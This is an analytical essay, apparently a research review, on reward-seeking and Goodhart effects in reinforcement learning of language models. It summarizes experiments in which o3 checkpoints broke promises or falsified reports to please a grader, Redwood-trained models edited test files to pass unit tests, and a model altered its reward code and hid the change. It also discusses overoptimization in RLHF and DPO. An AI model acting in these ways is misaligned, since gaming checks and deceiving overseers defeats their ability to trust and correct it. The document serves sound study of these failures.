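Before seeing any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. The documents saying that the grader rewards task completion therefore changed little, while those saying that it rewards honesty led the model to keep its promise nine times out of ten. One explanation is that the model already expected the grader to reward task completion. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents brought the rate of broken promises well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made promise-keeping more salient, whichever party they described as wanting it. This should lower both rates, so it would not by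 itself explain the gap between them.

In a second task, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report, the gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

### Models trained to cheat on tests

Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The training rewarded any solution that passed the unit tests, and both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem.

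On short Python tasks, the gap in the grader's favour, averaged over the three parties set against the grader, was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. These figures cover only the choice between comprehensions and loops. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently formed the impression that its gpt-oss-120b model became reward-seeking faster and more openly than the Kimi model, which is mild evidence that the gap measures something real.

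This bears on whether specification gaming counts against Turner. Cheating does not imply reward-seeking, so Turner is right to distinguish them. A model can cheat out of narrow habit, for example by always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well if it believes its grader rewards good behaviour. But the documents never mentioned the exploits that Redwood's models had learned, and a habit of editing test files would not explain why a model changes how it writes lists when its beliefs about the grader change. In gpt-oss-120b at least, training that rewarded specification gaming seems to have also produced a more general tendency to please the grader.

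### How far to trust the trend

The late o3 checkpoint may simply have been better at recalling the documents. It did mention their claims more often in its reasoning, and those claims were nearly always about the grader. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only attempts where the model recalled the preferences correctly, and the average gap still grew. But this filter left very little data from the early checkpoint, at most 1.1% of attempts on each of ten task sets. It is also unclear whether better recall is a rival explanation, since a model that aims to satisfy its grader's preferences would presumably think about graders more.

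When the researchers instead stated the preferences in the prompt, both o3 checkpoints again sided with the grader, but the gap did not consistently grow over training. With the preferences in the user's message, the gap against OpenAI's leadership was 50 points at the early checkpoint and 48 at the late one, while the gap against users rose from 56 to 69. With the preferences in the system or developer message, which carry more authority, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps.

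Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the late checkpoint's tendency to reason at length about whether it is being tested. Tests of GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, show that prompt-based results can be fragile. When the preferences were in the user's message, the model favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons, but after the researchers added a short label hinting at a hidden purpose, it went against the grader by 9 and 5 points.

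The researchers prefer the document method partly on the grounds that it finds the increase they expected. This is somewhat circular, especially since the prompt-based method also passed a validation test in which the researchers told models whom to please. The better argument is that a model trained on documents has less reason to be suspicious, because its prompt contains no conflict between parties. That seems right, but the evidence for an increase still comes from only one method and one training run. The evidence that these checkpoints respond to what they believe the grader wants is stronger, because it comes from both methods.

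Højmark and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. They mostly used short programming tasks, whereas misaligned behaviour would do the most damage in long projects. They compared the grader with only three other parties, and something they did not include, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the model more. Their measure also does not distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

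### Reward tampering and Turner's test

Turner's evidence for step 1 concerns a different behaviour. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, first by flattering users' political views and later by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. After training, they gave it access for the first time to code that appeared to compute its reward. They report that it changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, rather than the 8 of 33,000 that Turner gives. In 7 of those 45 trials, the model also edited the tests that would have revealed the change.

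The correction does not much affect Turner's point, since 0.14% is still very low. But a comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, so training on gameable tasks had some effect.

The low rate is compatible with the o3 results, because the o3 checkpoints sought the grader's approval through ordinary actions, such as choosing quotation marks or breaking a promise, that don't require touching the code that computes the reward. One reader of Turner's follow-up, *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, expected a model to become motivated by literal reward only if it had come across opportunities to obtain it in training, and thought this would rarely happen in a commercial training run. Almost every task, however, gives a model an opportunity to guess what a grader wants.

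Turner's 2025 test for a reward optimizer requires a system to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks, to do so as a result of standard training, and to try to influence the reward signal itself. The 87% figure doesn't count toward the 70% threshold because the model believed that the grader rewarded task completion, so it could pursue both reward and the task by giving up only its honesty. The 9% figure is more relevant because the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and it left the assignment unfinished in 91% of attempts. This resembles giving up the task for reward, but keeping a promise is itself a good reason not to use the tool, and the early checkpoint kept its promise 76% of the time. Two honesty tasks also fall short of the diverse set the test requires.

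The results from the checkpoints come closer to showing that the behaviour results from standard training. The documents gave the model a belief about the grader but did not instruct it to act on that belief, and the gap was much larger after more reinforcement learning. But breaking a promise to a supervisor does not affect the reward signal, so the checkpoints were not trying to influence it. Some checkpoints also searched for grading scripts and read them, which is not tampering. The 2026 results therefore do not refute Turner's prediction.

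These results do count against step 1, which also rules out aiming at reward without tampering. By the definition in *Reward is not the optimization target*, the model that answered 4 chose as a reward optimizer would. Højmark and colleagues picked that example by hand, so it cannot show that the model reliably chooses this way. But the large gaps on style and honesty are strong evidence that the late checkpoint had at least some tendency to aim at its grader's approval.

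### How reward-seeking could emerge

If a policy can get high reward without thinking about reward, it is not obvious why training would make it think about reward. *Physics of RL*, an essay based on a mathematical toy model, offers a possible answer, but the theory is untested. The essay proposes experiments but reports none.

Suppose that in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, a model reasons about what will be rewarded and acts on its conclusion. Let s be its average reward when it does this, its reward-seeking skill, and l its average reward when it does not, its local skill. Then

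expected reward = p s + (1 − p) l.

Training pushes p up as long as s is greater than l. Suppose p starts at 0.01, with s at 0.6 and l at 0.4. Reasoning about reward earns more reward, but the model does it in only 1% of attempts, so the local skill gets 99% of the practice. In the toy model, each skill improves faster with more use. If l catches up with s before p has grown much, p stops rising, and the model ends up with good habits for the task and rarely thinks about its grader.

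Training in more environments can change the outcome. Reasoning about the grader may be useful in all of them, while skill at one kind of task may be useless in another. Suppose that half of every push on p in one environment carries over to each of the others. With 100 environments, the total push on p in each is then 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 times what it would be with one. If local skills do not carry over, each improves only through practice in its own environment, so with enough environments p can become large before the local skills catch up. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments this takes, and in the essay's simulations the relationship is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

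This result depends on assumptions that favour it. Reward-seeking must make the model more skilled on average, and must carry over between environments at least as well as local skills do. The toy model also assumes that improving at a task without thinking about reward does not help the model when it does think about reward. The essay acknowledges that this last assumption is probably unrealistic, though relaxing it would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

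One commenter objected that the toy model assumes that skills require no resources. If reward-seeking works only by drawing on the local skill for each task, a model might do better to improve that skill and ignore the grader. The commenter also noted that arithmetic, too, carries over well between tasks, but has nothing to do with seeking reward. Another reader thought that motives specific to one context might make the best strategies easier to find. These objections seem reasonable, but only experiments could show how much they matter.

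The starting value of p matters too. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries first. This fits Turner's later concession that language models know about reward before reinforcement learning begins. A small maze agent that starts from random weights has no concept of reward, so its p is effectively zero and training has nothing to amplify.

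The o3 results are consistent with the theory but do not test it, because nobody varied the number of environments. Reward-seeking increased in Redwood's models even though their training consisted entirely of coding tasks. That may be evidence against the importance of variety, or a large collection of coding tasks may already be varied enough.

### What follows for the argument

Step 1 still looks plausible for small agents that learn from scratch, which none of these results concern. We can no longer safely assume it for language models that have been through a lot of reinforcement learning. It may also hold for a model in one setting but not in another. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs, and suggest that a model might follow rough habits of pleasing users in conversation but reason explicitly about graders when it writes code.

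If a policy does seek reward, step 1 fails, and step 2 gives no protection because the policy now aims at the proxy. It can consider several answers and pick the one it expects the grader to score highest, so the policy itself adds selection pressure on the grader's score. In the earlier example of mazes with a faulty sensor, the policy had to reach the tiled corner by chance during training before the updates could favour stopping there. A policy that sought reward and learned of a similar fault in a new maze could exploit it on the first visit.

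The experiments don't show how far such a policy would push the score, because they measured only which of two options a model chose, such as single or double quotation marks. A model that tends to choose the option the grader scores higher might still give ordinary answers, for which the score remains a fair guide to quality. To give answers for which the score is misleading, the model would also have to be able to find them and predict that the grader would score them highly.

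## Training as the source of selection on the proxy

According to step 2, extremal Goodhart needs something that aims at the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition has no such requirement, but that doesn't settle whether ordinary training ever carries a policy to the extremes. The intuition behind step 2 is that a policy that has learned to choose values of x near 2 will keep choosing them when larger ones become available. This seems right for a policy that has stopped learning, but larger values may also become available during training.

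### The toy example under policy gradient

Take the functions from the toy example, with a true value of 10x − x² and a proxy of 8x, and let a policy choose x. The policy is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 and an adjustable mean μ, which starts at 1. On each trial, the policy draws a value of x and receives a reward r of 8x. REINFORCE then changes the mean by

Δμ = α (r − b)(x − μ) / 0.25.

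Here α is the step size, set to 0.01, and 0.25 is the variance of the distribution. Let the baseline b be the policy's current average reward, 8μ. If the first draw is 1.5, the reward is 12, which is 4 above average, and the mean rises by 0.01 × 4 × 2 = 0.08. If the first draw is 0.5, the reward is 4 below average, and the update moves the mean away from the draw, so the mean again rises by 0.08. On average, the mean rises by 0.08 per update, whatever its current value, because the proxy has the same slope everywhere.

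| Updates | Mean of x | Average proxy value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 8.75 |
| 25 | 3 | 24 | 20.75 |
| 50 | 5 | 40 | 24.75 |
| 75 | 7 | 56 | 20.75 |
| 100 | 9 | 72 | 8.75 |
| 113 | 10.04 | 80.32 | −0.65 |
| 125 | 11 | 88 | −11.25 |

The policy passes the point where true value is highest after 50 updates, and after about 113 its average true value is negative. The policy consists of two numbers. It contains neither the formula 8x nor any estimate of its reward, and it doesn't compare values of x before choosing one. At the start, it almost never draws a value as high as 5, which is eight standard deviations above its mean. But each update shifts the whole distribution slightly, and the next draws come from the shifted distribution.

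A defender of step 2 could say that the training algorithm aims at the proxy, since it uses the reward in every update. This would support step 2 but undermine step 3. If all model-free training involves something that aims at the proxy, it no longer follows that extremes arise mainly in planners and search. The argument works only if the policy itself has an aim, which this policy does not.

The result holds only if training continues for long enough and large values of x are available during training. If the environment had capped x at 2 during training and an engineer had removed the cap afterwards, the policy would have stayed near 2, as the intuition behind step 2 suggests. The example also uses an unrealistically simple policy and a proxy that rises forever. It shows that extremal Goodhart can occur without an aim, but only experiments on neural networks can show whether it does in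 practice.

### An experiment with a gold reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the founding experiment on this question. It concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's score is a proxy for what people think of the answers.

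Measuring how people's opinions change as the score rises would require a very large number of human comparisons. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with another reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true objective. They produced 100,000 comparisons by pairing answers to the same prompt and always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They held out a tenth of the comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

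The policy was a version of GPT-3, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained to imitate human demonstrations. The researchers optimized against the proxies either by using PPO to adjust the policy's weights or by leaving the weights alone and using best-of-n sampling with the proxy score. Neither method used the gold reward, which the researchers computed only to track how it changed.

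Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. This pattern is an average over many prompts, and individual prompts are much noisier. One prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 by proxy score described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge's.

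### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. They found simple formulas for the gold score R in terms of d, the square root of this divergence:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

PPO: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

The score starts at zero by convention. The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α determines how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β determines how much is subtracted from it as optimization continues.

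The gold score R peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. At one point the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For PPO, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. If optimization continues, the gold score falls back to its starting level at twice the peak distance under best-of-n and about 2.7 times under PPO.

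Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several candidates and keeping the ones that fit the data best, not by deriving them from a theory. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is particularly good because they chose it using values of n up to 1,000, about 6 nats of KL divergence, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The PPO formula probably fails for very small d, since its slope becomes infinite at zero.

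The toy example has a similar curve. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.5, the KL divergence is twice the squared difference between their means, so d = 1.41(μ − 1). The gain in average true value is d(5.66 − 0.5d), which peaks at d = 5.66, where the mean of x is 5. This formula has the best-of-n form even though a policy gradient produced the curve. The KL divergence also grows with the square of the number of updates, and Gao and colleagues observed roughly the same growth under PPO. The toy example does not explain why the logarithmic formula fits PPO better.

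### PPO compared with best-of-n

Of the two methods, only best-of-n sampling searches at run time. If extremal Goodhart arose mainly from run-time search, the gold score should fall under best-of-n and fall little or not at all under PPO, but it fell under both.

PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak. Gao and colleagues suggest that best-of-n stays close to the initial policy, since its KL divergence grows only roughly with log n, whereas each PPO update starts from where the previous one left the policy. Some of PPO's changes may also have no effect on either score. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize.

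The results looked much more alike when the methods were compared at equal proxy scores instead. PPO initially had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-n, but then reached a higher peak gold score. So the decline seems to depend largely on how far selection has pushed the proxy score, and much less on whether it acts on outputs or on weights. This is strong evidence against step 3, the claim that search makes most of the difference.

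It is somewhat weaker evidence against step 2, because nobody tested whether the PPO policies aimed at reward. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. That assumption is untested but plausible, and it would be surprising if models of that size had reasoned about their reward models as the late o3 checkpoint did about its grader.

### Why the decline looks like extremal Goodhart

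A falling gold score does not by itself show which kind of Goodhart effect is responsible. Gao and colleagues first considered regressional Goodhart. If the gold reward and the noise in the proxy are independent and normally distributed, selecting answers whose proxy score is s points above average gives an expected gold gain of

s × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has a third of the gold reward's variance, the gold score rises by 0.75 points for every point of proxy score. More noise shrinks this fraction but never makes it negative, so regressional Goodhart of this kind cannot make the gold score fall.

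Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart. As optimization changes the policy, its answers become less like the ones in the reward model's training data, and the relation between proxy and gold scores weakens. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data. The reward model may then score longer answers higher without limit, and selection will favour answers that are far too long. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

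On this interpretation, regressional Goodhart lowers α, while β mostly measures extremal Goodhart. The results for different proxies fit this fairly well. Under PPO, a single value of α worked for reward models of all sizes, while β fell smoothly with size, as one would expect if larger models are more reliable on unfamiliar answers. More training data also improved gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance.

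This is still an interpretation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise that violated their assumptions could also lower the gold score, and they did not separately measure how the proxy's errors grew as answers became less familiar. But the experiment closely fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, because selection on a proxy moved the policy into a region where higher proxy scores no longer went with higher gold scores.

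### Policy size and repeated retraining

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. Repeating the comparison with a much larger reward model gave similar results. If overoptimization came from policies working out how to exploit the proxy, one might have expected the more capable policy to overoptimize faster.

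This fits the view that the selection came from training rather than from the policy's own capability. But the evidence is modest, because two sizes cannot establish a trend and behaviour in some other environments changes abruptly as policies become more capable.

The formula for PPO also suggests how much developers could gain by retraining the reward model as they go. Suppose they divide the training into k rounds, each covering a distance of d/k, and collect new comparisons for a new reward model before each round. If α and β stay the same and distances add up across rounds, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

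R(d) = d (α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score at a given distance d. The peak moves to k times its original distance and becomes k times as high. Retraining does not change the α term, so it would help with extremal Goodhart but not with regressional Goodhart. This makes sense if the problem comes from the policy moving away from the reward model's data, since each round collects data where the policy now is.

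Gao and colleagues did not test this formula, and they expect it to fail when k is large. The toy example gives another reason for caution. Retraining in that example would mean measuring the true value near the current mean and drawing a new line. The line would have a slope of 2 at x = 4, so training would continue to raise the mean, and a slope of −2 at x = 6, so training would lower it towards 5. Retraining would prevent the collapse, but the true value could never exceed 25, whereas the formula allows it to rise in proportion to k. The constants α and β would change because there is less left to gain near the optimum.

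### The same curve without a reward model

Some newer methods train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It takes pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, and adjusts the policy to make that answer more likely relative to the other, using the initial policy as a reference. The policy does not generate answers during training.

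In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They varied how far the models could move from their starting points. They had no gold reward model, so they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to the ones in the dataset.

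The win rate again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Models that were free to move far from their starting policy often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The PPO formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The exact shape of the decline therefore seems to matter less than the fact that it occurs under such different methods. The decline varied in severity, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none.

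Rafailov and colleagues found that the smallest policy overoptimized the most, in contrast to what Gao and colleagues found. The two results may be compatible, because after DPO the policy also serves as an implicit reward model, which scores an answer by how much more likely the policy makes it than the initial policy did. A smaller policy is therefore a smaller reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that smaller reward models lead to more overoptimization. Rafailov and colleagues also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length when they extrapolated beyond their data.

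They attribute the decline to the comparisons, which cover only a tiny part of all possible answers and provide little information about the rest. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each preferred once. DPO then requires only that the policy give these two answers equal probability. The policy could give each of them 50%, but it could also give each 1% and put 98% on the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial environment, the researchers confirmed that all three methods can shift substantial probability to unseen sequences.

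The policy receives no rewards in these methods, so they are not model-free reinforcement learning and the results do not bear on step 1. The results are relevant to step 2 because training gave the policy no score to pursue. The mechanism differs somewhat from the toy example, in which every update favoured higher values of x. Here the training objective may neither favour nor disfavour unseen answers, and probability can move to them as a side effect. This can reasonably be called extremal Goodhart if the proxy is agreement with the recorded preferences, but it is a less clear case than PPO.

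### How much optimization the data can support

A reward model becomes unreliable because it has learned from limited data, so the amount of data should determine how much optimization it can withstand. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean law. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposed one, finding that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows.

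They derived it from a simple model in which the gold rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of the answers is relevant to any given prompt. The policy can use the comparisons to choose among relevant answers, and its expected gain is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The data limit the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the policy has information about at most 2pM relevant ones on average. Even if the policy always found the best of these, its gain would grow very slowly with their number, because the maximum of many normal draws does. For example, if M is 100,000 and p is 0.01, then log(1 + 2pM) is 7.6 and the gain is at most 3.9σ. Allowing more than 7.6 nats of KL divergence does not raise this limit, and ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to about 4.4σ.

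Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on M, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each achieved. When the preferences contained no noise, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation. For the larger proxies without noise, it fitted significantly better than log M itself, but for the smallest proxy they could not statistically distinguish the two.

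Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and exponential tilting, which takes answers from the initial policy and gives those with higher proxy scores more weight. Tilting approximates the best policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty could produce, but it doesn't update the network's parameters. They did not test PPO and leave tests with trained policies to future work, so the law may not describe the policies that policy-gradient training passes through.

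The theory also explains why the gain in gold score is limited, not why the score declines. Aouad and colleagues show that the limit is nearly achievable using a construction in which the proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's gold reward given the comparisons. More optimization against such a proxy can stop helping, but on average it cannot do harm. The gold score falls only if the reward model makes errors that an ideal estimate would not, such as rating very long answers as good with high confidence when its training data included none.

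### What theory adds

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a geometric explanation for why the true reward can rise and then fall. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The achievable frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. The proxy and true rewards each correspond to a direction in the space that contains it.

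Suppose only two of these frequencies matter, a and b. The proxy reward is a + b and the true reward is a − b/2. Both frequencies start at 0, a can be at most 1, and b can be at most 3. The proxy rises fastest if a and b increase equally, so training first moves to a = 1 and b = 1, where the proxy is 2 and the true reward is 0.5. Since a cannot increase further, training can then raise the proxy only by increasing b. At b = 3, the proxy is 4 and the true reward is −0.5.

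The true reward falls here because training reaches a boundary and has to change direction, as in Garrabrant's example of points in a disc. Karwowski and colleagues show that if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, both rewards increase until the first boundary. After that, a smaller angle makes a fall in the true reward less likely. If the true reward in the example were a + b/2, it would keep rising up to b = 3.

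The researchers tested how often the true reward falls after an initial rise, using many pairs of proxy and true rewards in small artificial environments such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. This happened in 19.3% of cases, so overoptimization is far from inevitable. However, the percentage depends on how the researchers generated the rewards and is weak evidence of how often overoptimization happens in commercial training.

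More importantly for step 2, Karwowski and colleagues computed these policies with value iteration, which uses a complete model of the environment, rather than with a policy gradient. They varied the strength of optimization, and at the highest strength the policy is optimal for the proxy. They expect most training algorithms to follow roughly the path in their geometric account, because gradient methods also move in directions that raise the proxy quickly. This is plausible, but a policy gradient with limited exploration might stop before it reaches the boundary where optimizing the proxy can start to lower the true reward.

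Optimality matters even more in the results of *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). The paper examines whether a penalty on KL divergence can control the error in the proxy, meaning the proxy reward minus the true reward. The answer depends on how often very large errors occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare, but much more common than in a normal distribution.

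Suppose the initial policy gives an answer with a proxy score above t with probability t⁻³, so its scores are heavy-tailed. For t = 1,000, this probability is one in a billion. A new policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains about 10 points of average proxy reward, and its KL divergence from the initial policy is 0.15 nats. For t = 1,000,000, it can gain the same 10 points by giving such answers once in 100,000 times, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the probability were e⁻ᵗ, which is not heavy-tailed, both changes would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

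When the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can obtain arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the initial policy. If the extreme scores are all error, the true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward becomes arbitrarily high as the KL penalty weakens.

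Both results concern policies that exist or are optimal, but training may not find them. A policy gradient can reinforce only answers that the policy has produced, and the policy would probably never produce an answer whose probability is one in a billion. Turner makes the same point about convergence theorems. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on training dynamics, and think it more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence would grow.

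They also found little sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they examined. They sampled tens of thousands of texts and used an optimization method to search for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best of these inputs 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats for a gain of less than 0.03 points.

Heavy tails therefore probably do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the error was not independent of the true reward, because the features that raise the error may also make answers worse. The toy example has this kind of dependence, since its error, 8x − (10x − x²) = x² − 2x, grows at large x while the true value falls.

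### The reply that these are failures of training

A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that these are failures of the training process, which developers can see while it is running. The defender would say that the argument was always about how finished policies behave, and that a competent developer would stop training before performance on the true objective began to fall.

This is partly right. If an engineer stops the toy policy after 50 updates, it will keep choosing values near 5, even if values up to 1,000 become available, because nothing moves it towards the extreme without further training. The declines are also gradual, at least on average over many prompts. Someone who checked the toy policy's true value every 25 updates would see 20.75, 24.75 and 20.75, and could easily go back to the second version.

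But these checks require a measure of the true objective. Training automatically produces a proxy score, which can keep rising while the policy gets worse. Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. For models of a given size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's summaries and either its training loss or how accurately its implicit reward model predicted preferences. Researchers detected the decline in these experiments by scoring outputs with a gold reward or GPT-4.

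Developers can ask people to judge samples of the output, which will often be enough for tasks like summarizing a Reddit post. This check is less reliable when a bad result can look good. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. People watching the training would have seen steady improvement. Gao and colleagues note that their own experiment leaves out this mismatch between people's judgements and what they want.

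A developer without a good measure of the true objective could stop training early as a precaution, but would have to decide when. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected the gold score much as early stopping did and did not improve the score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that prevented a decline in true reward in every case they tested. The rule requires an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, which a developer may not know, and using it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment.

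The reply is therefore reasonable advice where independent checks are easy to run and trustworthy, but it does not justify step 2, because a detectable failure still counts as a failure and the finished policy keeps the effects of its training. A toy policy whose training stops after 125 updates will keep choosing values near 11 for as long as anyone uses it. The defender can still make the narrower claim that a policy which neither searches nor seeks reward does not move further towards the extreme after training ends. This holds only until someone resumes training on the same proxy, for example by updating a deployed model on its users' ratings.

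## What search at run time adds

According to step 3, proxy-breaking extremes arise mainly in planners and other search procedures. The decline that Gao and colleagues found under PPO counts against "mainly". But the step's weaker claim, that search makes extremes easier to reach and can reach them after training has ended, may well be true.

### How a planner chooses its actions

Besides its model of the environment, a typical planner has a value estimate, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given state and so saves the planner from simulating the future to its end. To choose an action, the planner

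1. lists candidate sequences of actions, here two steps long;
2. uses the model to predict the rewards r₀ and r₁ along each sequence and the state s₂ where it ends;
3. gives each sequence the score r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V(s₂), where V is the value estimate and γ sets how much later rewards count;
4. takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, observes the result and starts again.

Every term in the score is a prediction, so a sequence can win because it is good or because the predictions err in its favour. The more sequences the planner compares, the larger the error in the winner's score is likely to be. This is called the optimizer's curse. Suppose 100 sequences are all worth 10, and the planner's scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The winning sequence will score about 12.5 but still be worth 10. This is regressional Goodhart, and it does no harm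 here because no other sequence was better.

Search can lead a planner to choose a worse plan when the scores are less reliable for some plans than for others. Suppose the planner compares equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar plans. Familiar plans are worth 10 and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 1, while unfamiliar plans are worth 0 and their errors have a standard deviation of 5.

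| Plans of each kind | Best familiar score | Best unfamiliar score | How often an unfamiliar plan wins | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 46% | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 98% | 0.2 |

The rows differ only in the number of plans. With ten of each kind, the highest-scoring plan is usually a good one. With a thousand of each, it is nearly always a worthless plan that the planner has badly overrated. Extra computing power is therefore enough to cause extremal Goodhart, because it lets the planner consider more plans.

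A planner with estimates of its scoring errors could discount unfamiliar plans. But those estimates would have to be accurate for plans that nobody has tried, and a large enough search would also find plans for which the estimates were too low.

### A frozen policy with more computing power

If a policy has stopped learning and does the same calculation for every action, a faster computer only gives the same action probabilities sooner. If the toy policy stops training when its mean is 5, a million draws would include one or two near 7.4, but nothing would pick them out.

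Step 3 is therefore partly right. Giving a planner ten times as much computing power can change what it does, even if its model and value estimate stay the same. A developer who has tested a planner only with a small search budget can't assume it will behave the same way with a large one. This worry doesn't arise for a simple frozen policy.

### The toy example under search

However, explicit search does not always reach an extreme. Best-of-1,000 sampling draws 1,000 values of x from the untrained toy policy, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and keeps the one that scores highest on the proxy 8x. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen x is about 2.6, and the true value rises from 8.75 to about 19. The earlier planner searches on the same proxy but can choose any x up to 12, so it picks 12, where the true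 value is −24.

KL divergence helps to show the difference. For an output that scores higher than a fraction F of the starting policy's outputs, best-of-n multiplies the probability density by nFⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the outputs that best-of-n keeps. Since log F averages −1/n over those outputs, the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, this is about 5.9 nats. The table compares it with other ways of selecting on the same proxy.

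| Procedure | Typical x | Average true value | KL divergence from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 1 | 8.75 | 0 |
| Best-of-1,000 from the starting policy | 2.6 | 19.3 | 5.9 |
| Policy gradient, 50 updates | 5 | 24.75 | 32 |
| Best-of-1,000 after 50 updates | 6.6 | 22.4 | 64 |
| Policy gradient, 125 updates | 11 | −11.25 | 200 |
| Planner free to choose up to 12 | 12 | −24 | unbounded |

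Best-of-n could in principle reach the same values as training. However, the starting policy needs about 1.6 quadrillion attempts to draw a value of 5 or more, and best-of-n would have to make that many for every answer. Training reaches that value with 50 updates, which don't have to be repeated for each answer. The KL divergence is similar for the two methods, at about 34 nats for best-of-n and 32 for training, so it is a poor measure of how much work each one takes.

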